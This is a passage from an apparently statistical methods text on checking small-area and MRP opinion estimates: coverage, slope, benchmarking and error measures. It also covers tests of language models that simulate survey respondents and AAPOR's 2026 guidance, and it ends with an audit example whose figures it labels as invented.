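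Good predictors make this overlap less important. In *Evaluation of Small Area Estimation Methods* (2001), Brown, Chambers and colleagues tested unemployment estimates for 406 British districts against direct estimates from the same survey. Their model relied heavily on the number of people claiming unemployment benefits in each district. Over five years, the slopes ranged from 0.989 to 1.017, and none differed significantly from 1. These slopes are for the square root of the number of unemployed people, so they partly reflect differences in district population. For unemployment rates in the final year, the slope was 1.059 with a standard error of 0.048, which is also consistent with 1.

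### Coverage, fit and agreement with larger groups

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples, and a statistician can check this for each group by drawing repeated samples from a large survey. Checking each group matters because average coverage can be correct even when coverage for one group is far too low. In the earlier example with ten groups, the pooled intervals had average coverage of 95%, but they contained the true value about 99% of the time for nine groups and 61% of the time for the minority.

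Buttice and Highton found a similar pattern when they simulated 50 states with 90% intervals. In the condition with average coverage closest to 90%, at 91%, only 24 states had coverage between 85% and 95%, while 10 had lower coverage and 16 had higher. In Kim's Korean test, MRP's intervals were too narrow even on average.

A statistician who doesn't have the true values can compare the pooled intervals with those around the direct estimates. Two independent 95% intervals of equal width for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time, so overlap is too easy a test. Brown and colleagues therefore shorten the intervals until they should overlap 95% of the time. With equal standard errors, each interval then extends 1.39 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The shortened intervals did not overlap in 2.7% to 4.2% of the British districts, compared with the expected 5%, so the model's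 intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide.

Brown and colleagues also measure overall fit. For each district, they square the gap between the direct and model-based estimates and divide it by the sum of the two estimated variances. They then add up the results. If the model is right, the total should be about equal to the number of districts. It was between 350 and 378 for the 406 districts, which they thought almost too good. They suggest that the model's error estimates were too large.

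The fit test can miss serious over-shrinkage because it assumes that the two estimates are nearly independent. Suppose σ and τ are both 10 points, but a model underestimates τ and puts only 25% of the weight on each group's own data. The squared gaps between the two estimates then average 112.5, and the two variances used in the test add up to 125. Dividing each squared gap by 125 and summing across groups gives about 90% of the number of groups, which looks like a good fit. If direct estimates from an independent sample were regressed on the model's estimates, the expected slope would be 2 instead of 1, which would indicate over-shrinkage.

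Survey statisticians also add up the estimates for many small groups and compare the total with a direct estimate for all of them together, which is much less noisy. They call this benchmarking or calibration. Researchers used this check to show that Medicare's model had underestimated death rates at small hospitals. Agencies often then rescale the small estimates to match the larger totals, but the check is only informative before this step, because afterwards the totals always agree.

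Brown and colleagues compared their model's estimates with direct estimates for regions, types of area and six age and sex groups. Most differences were small. Among the age and sex groups, the largest was always for women aged 50 and over, whose unemployment the model underestimated by 1.8% to 3.9%. Fewer unemployed women of that age claimed benefits than the model assumed, or at least the relationship between unemployment and claiming benefits was different for them than for other people.

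Benchmarking only detects errors that are in the same direction. Complete pooling matches the national total exactly, because overestimates for some groups offset underestimates for others. A useful benchmark therefore combines groups for which the model is likely to err in the same direction, such as all small groups or all groups with a particular history.

Finally, a statistician can report the error for the worst-served group as well as the average error across groups. The largest of many measured errors is partly due to chance, so it will usually overstate that group's true error. One solution is to split the benchmark respondents in half at random, use one half to find the worst-served group, and use the other half to measure that group's error.

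### The error for one fixed group

The standard error reported with a pooled estimate can be far too small for an unusual group. It usually comes from the model-based mean squared error, which averages over all the samples the poll might have drawn and all the true values a group might have had. For groups of 25 respondents with σ and τ at 10 points, this is wσ², or 50. Pfeffermann and Ben-hur (2019), in *Estimation of Randomization Mean Square Error in Small Area Estimation*, contrast this with the design-based mean squared error, which keeps the group's true value fixed and averages only over samples. For a minority 25 points from the average, the design-based error is the 181 calculated earlier. The pollster would report a standard error of about 7 points for an estimate that is typically off by more than 13.

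Statisticians have good methods for estimating the model-based error. Prasad and Rao published a standard one in 1990, and later researchers extended it to other models. These methods start from wσ² and add terms for the uncertainty in the regression coefficients and in τ². But even with these terms, when all groups share one target, any two with the same sampling variance get the same model-based error, however far their true values are from the average.

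Rao and colleagues note that, if the model is valid, the average difference between the model-based and design-based errors approaches zero as the number of groups grows. The model-based error therefore describes the estimates well as a whole, but it does not show the bias for an individual group.

National statistical agencies often prefer the design-based error because it means the same thing as the standard errors they publish for ordinary survey results. The difficulty is that it depends on δ, the group's true distance from the average, which nobody knows. If μ, τ and σ are known, the poll provides an unbiased estimate of the design-based error:

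(2w − 1)σ² + (1−w)²(y − μ)².

For the minority, whose direct estimate is 30%, this gives 156. Over repeated polls, the estimated squared error would average 181, the correct figure, but its standard deviation would be about 130. It can also be negative. If τ is 5 points, so that w is 20%, a group with a direct estimate of 50% gets an estimated squared error of −44.

Rao and colleagues propose a compromise that gives the design-based estimate a weight of w and the model-based estimate the rest. If the result is negative, they use the model-based estimate alone. For the minority, the compromise is 103, which is still too low but much closer to 181 than 50 is. The more a group's estimate depends on the average, the less weight the compromise gives to evidence that the average doesn't suit that group.

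Pfeffermann and Ben-hur instead simulate populations from the model and calculate the design-based error in them exactly. They then learn how this error relates to quantities measurable in a real survey, and apply that relationship to the original data. Because the simulated populations come from the same model, they may contain few groups as unusual as the one that worries the pollster.

Drawing repeated samples from a large survey avoids the problem, because the full survey supplies δ. Buttice and Highton averaged each state's estimates over 200 samples and compared the average with the state's true value. Averaging over more samples of the same size would not remove the remaining bias, which was typically about half the standard deviation of opinion across states.

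### When the benchmark is noisy too

All these checks are hardest for small groups, because even a large survey may contain few of their members. To measure support in one group with a margin of error of 5 points, a survey needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²,

or about 385 respondents from that group. If weighting increases the margin as much as it did for Asian adults in Pew's reference survey, the number rises to about 680. For a minority that makes up 1% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 38,500 people to include 385 of its members.

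*Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* reports that 68 of 140 Canadian cities had fewer than 100 people in the Labour Force Survey sample, and that direct unemployment rates for most of these were too imprecise to publish. Statistics Canada's *Labour Statistics* describes the agency's monthly model-based figures for such places and diagnostics for validating the model.

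Noise in the benchmark makes groups look more different than they are, so a correct estimator can seem to shrink them too much. Suppose a benchmark survey has 100 respondents from each of 40 groups, which gives each group's figure a sampling variance of 25. If the benchmark figures have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, their variance is about 125. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 100, so the true values have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Estimates with a standard deviation of 7.1 points have 63% of the benchmark's spread, but 71% of the true spread.

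The same subtraction works for errors. If the benchmark is independent of the estimates, the average squared gap between them is the estimates' true mean squared error plus the benchmark's sampling variance. In this example, an average squared gap of 75 would mean a true mean squared error of 50. The sampling variance has to include the effects of weighting, or the correction will be too small.

Noise doesn't bias the slope of truth on estimate, but it lowers the slope of estimate on truth, in this example from 0.5 to 0.4. Someone who mistakenly fitted estimate on truth would therefore see flattening where there is none, because that slope is below 1 even without noise and noise lowers it further.

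When there are few groups, the slope is uncertain even with the best pooling weight. With these 40 groups, its standard error is about 0.2 at that weight, so a slope of 1.3 would be weak evidence of too much shrinkage. Using many questions reduces the uncertainty, but less than it would if different respondents answered each question. If a survey happened to reach unusually conservative members of a group, the error would affect the group's results on many questions. Resampling whole respondents and whole questions, instead of single answers, accounts for this.

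The worst-group error is especially sensitive to noise. If 40 groups each have 385 benchmark respondents, even perfect estimates would typically appear about 6 points off in the worst group.

Buttice and Highton's test had this problem too. For one abortion question, they treated 95 respondents as the population of Vermont. The average of those responses has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate of opinion in the real Vermont. MRP predicts state opinion partly from how the real state voted, so it may look less accurate when those 95 people are unrepresentative of the state. Buttice and Highton argue that their measure of how well the predictors fit accounts for this. Adding the same respondents' average ideology as a predictor hardly changed their results.

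### Cheap checks of a language model

Collecting benchmark data for small groups is expensive, so it makes sense to reject bad models first. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two tests that need little or no survey data. The researchers tried the tests on nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5-mini, by asking each model how harmful men, women and the average person would consider various claims.

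One test checks whether a model's estimates for groups are consistent with its estimate for the average person. If a model estimates that men rate a claim 2 out of 6 and women rate it 4, its estimate for the average person should be between 2 and 4. Neumann and colleagues required the average to lie between the two groups for at least 80% of claims, and only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim about a topic, and 19 combinations passed. When a model gives men and women nearly the same rating, a little random variation can push the average outside the range between them, so some failures may be a side effect of flattening.

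The other test compares the subgroup differences a model produces with those experts would expect. For example, men and women should agree that a circle is round and disagree about some claims on abortion. Seven of the nine models produced a significant gender difference on claims that were obviously true or false, and the other two produced none on abortion.

Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 human ratings. The three versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender differences on topics that were not very divisive. The six other models understated the gender difference on abortion by 1.2 to 1.9 points on the six-point scale. Further training on ratings of 40 claims made one version of GPT-3.5 match the expected differences on every topic tested, but also made its answers less consistent.

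Passing these tests doesn't show that a model is accurate. A model that halved every real difference would still have an average between the two groups, and it could still show a difference on abortion and none on circles. But a large failure is a good reason to stop before collecting more data.

### Guidance from the pollsters' association

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, changed its rules on synthetic respondents in 2026. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and says researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Researchers who include AI-generated answers must identify them, explain how they were produced, give the number of human responses and describe any human checks on the output. Within 30 days of a request, they must also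 provide the unweighted sample size behind each subgroup estimate and enough detail to replicate their statistical models.

These rules would let a reader find out that a figure for a religious minority came from 25 people, or from none. They don't set a minimum accuracy for the figure, because the Code leaves recommendations on methods to other documents.

In May, an AAPOR task force published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which rates synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI it examined. The task force contrasts synthetic responses with MRP, which also estimates opinion in sparse groups but uses observed answers and explicit assumptions. A language model may extrapolate in ways that nobody can inspect, and the risk is greater for groups with few or no human respondents. The task force also suspects that models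 are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where synthetic answers would save the most money.

Rothschild and colleagues recommend that researchers set acceptable error levels before using a model and test it for the intended task on people from the target population. Ideally, a study that uses synthetic respondents should include some human ones. Researchers should also vary the prompts and models, because small changes in how a prompt describes someone can considerably shift the answers for sparsely represented groups. The report sets no universal accuracy threshold, and its views are those of the task force members, not necessarily of AAPOR's council.

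### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a polling firm wants to know whether a language model can estimate attitudes in eight income groups and eight religious groups. The numbers in this example are invented.

The firm first sets its test for success. It will add the differences the model estimates between groups to the national figure, and use the results for a set of groups only if their average squared error is at most 1.5 times MRP's. It also fixes the prompts, the model version and the method for converting output into percentages, so that it can't later choose whichever version performs best.

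Next, the firm selects 40 attitude questions that it recently asked real people. It hasn't published the results, so the model can't have learned them in training. It tests questions about people's circumstances separately, because models have reproduced group differences on those much better.

The firm interviews extra members of the smaller religions until every group has at least 400 respondents. The benchmark then has a sampling variance of about 6 for each group, ignoring the effect of weighting. For comparison, the firm also runs an ordinary poll of 1,000 other people and fits MRP to it, since this is what it would do without a language model.

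The table shows the average squared errors after subtracting 6 from each measured figure.

| Method | Income groups | Religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| National figure for every group | 64 | 100 |
| Model's own estimates | 53 | 113 |
| Model's differences added to the national figure | 28 | 88 |
| MRP from an ordinary poll | 20 | 45 |

The model's estimates are 5 points too high overall, which adds 25 to its squared errors. Setting the overall level to the national figure removes this error. The model then meets the firm's standard for income groups, but not for religious groups.

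When the firm regresses the benchmark's differences between groups on the model's, the slope is 1.0 for income and 2.0 for religion. The model therefore makes religious differences too small. If the firm had fitted one line to all 16 groups, the slope would have been 1.1, because the model's differences between income groups are much larger than those between religious groups and largely determine it.

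Doubling the model's differences between religious groups would correct the slope but would reduce the squared error only from 88 to 84. The correlation between the model's differences and the real ones is only 0.4, so the model is mostly wrong about which religious groups hold which views. For income, the correlation is 0.75. The firm could also give the model people's earlier answers with somebody else's profile, as Wang and colleagues did, to see whether the model uses anything beyond the label "high income".

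The firm then measures the spread of answers within each group on questions with a five-point scale. Among Protestants, the standard deviation is 1.2 for people and 1.0 for synthetic respondents. Among the small religious minority, it is 1.2 for people and 0.5 for synthetic respondents. The model makes the minority's answers look far more alike than they are. The errors in the table don't measure this because they concern only group averages.

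To find the worst-served group, the firm splits the benchmark respondents in half. In one half, the minority has the largest typical error, at 16 points. In the other half, its error is 14 points, or about 13.5 after subtracting the half-sample's larger sampling variance of 12.5 from the squared error. The firm also uses the errors on 20 of the questions to set a margin that should contain 95% of future errors, and tests it on the other 20. The margin contains the errors for 94% of all the estimates but only 70% of those for the minority.

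The firm decides to use the model for income groups on similar questions and to keep interviewing people about religion. Rothschild and colleagues warn that companies can change their models without notice, so the firm saves the prompts and benchmark answers to repeat the audit later.
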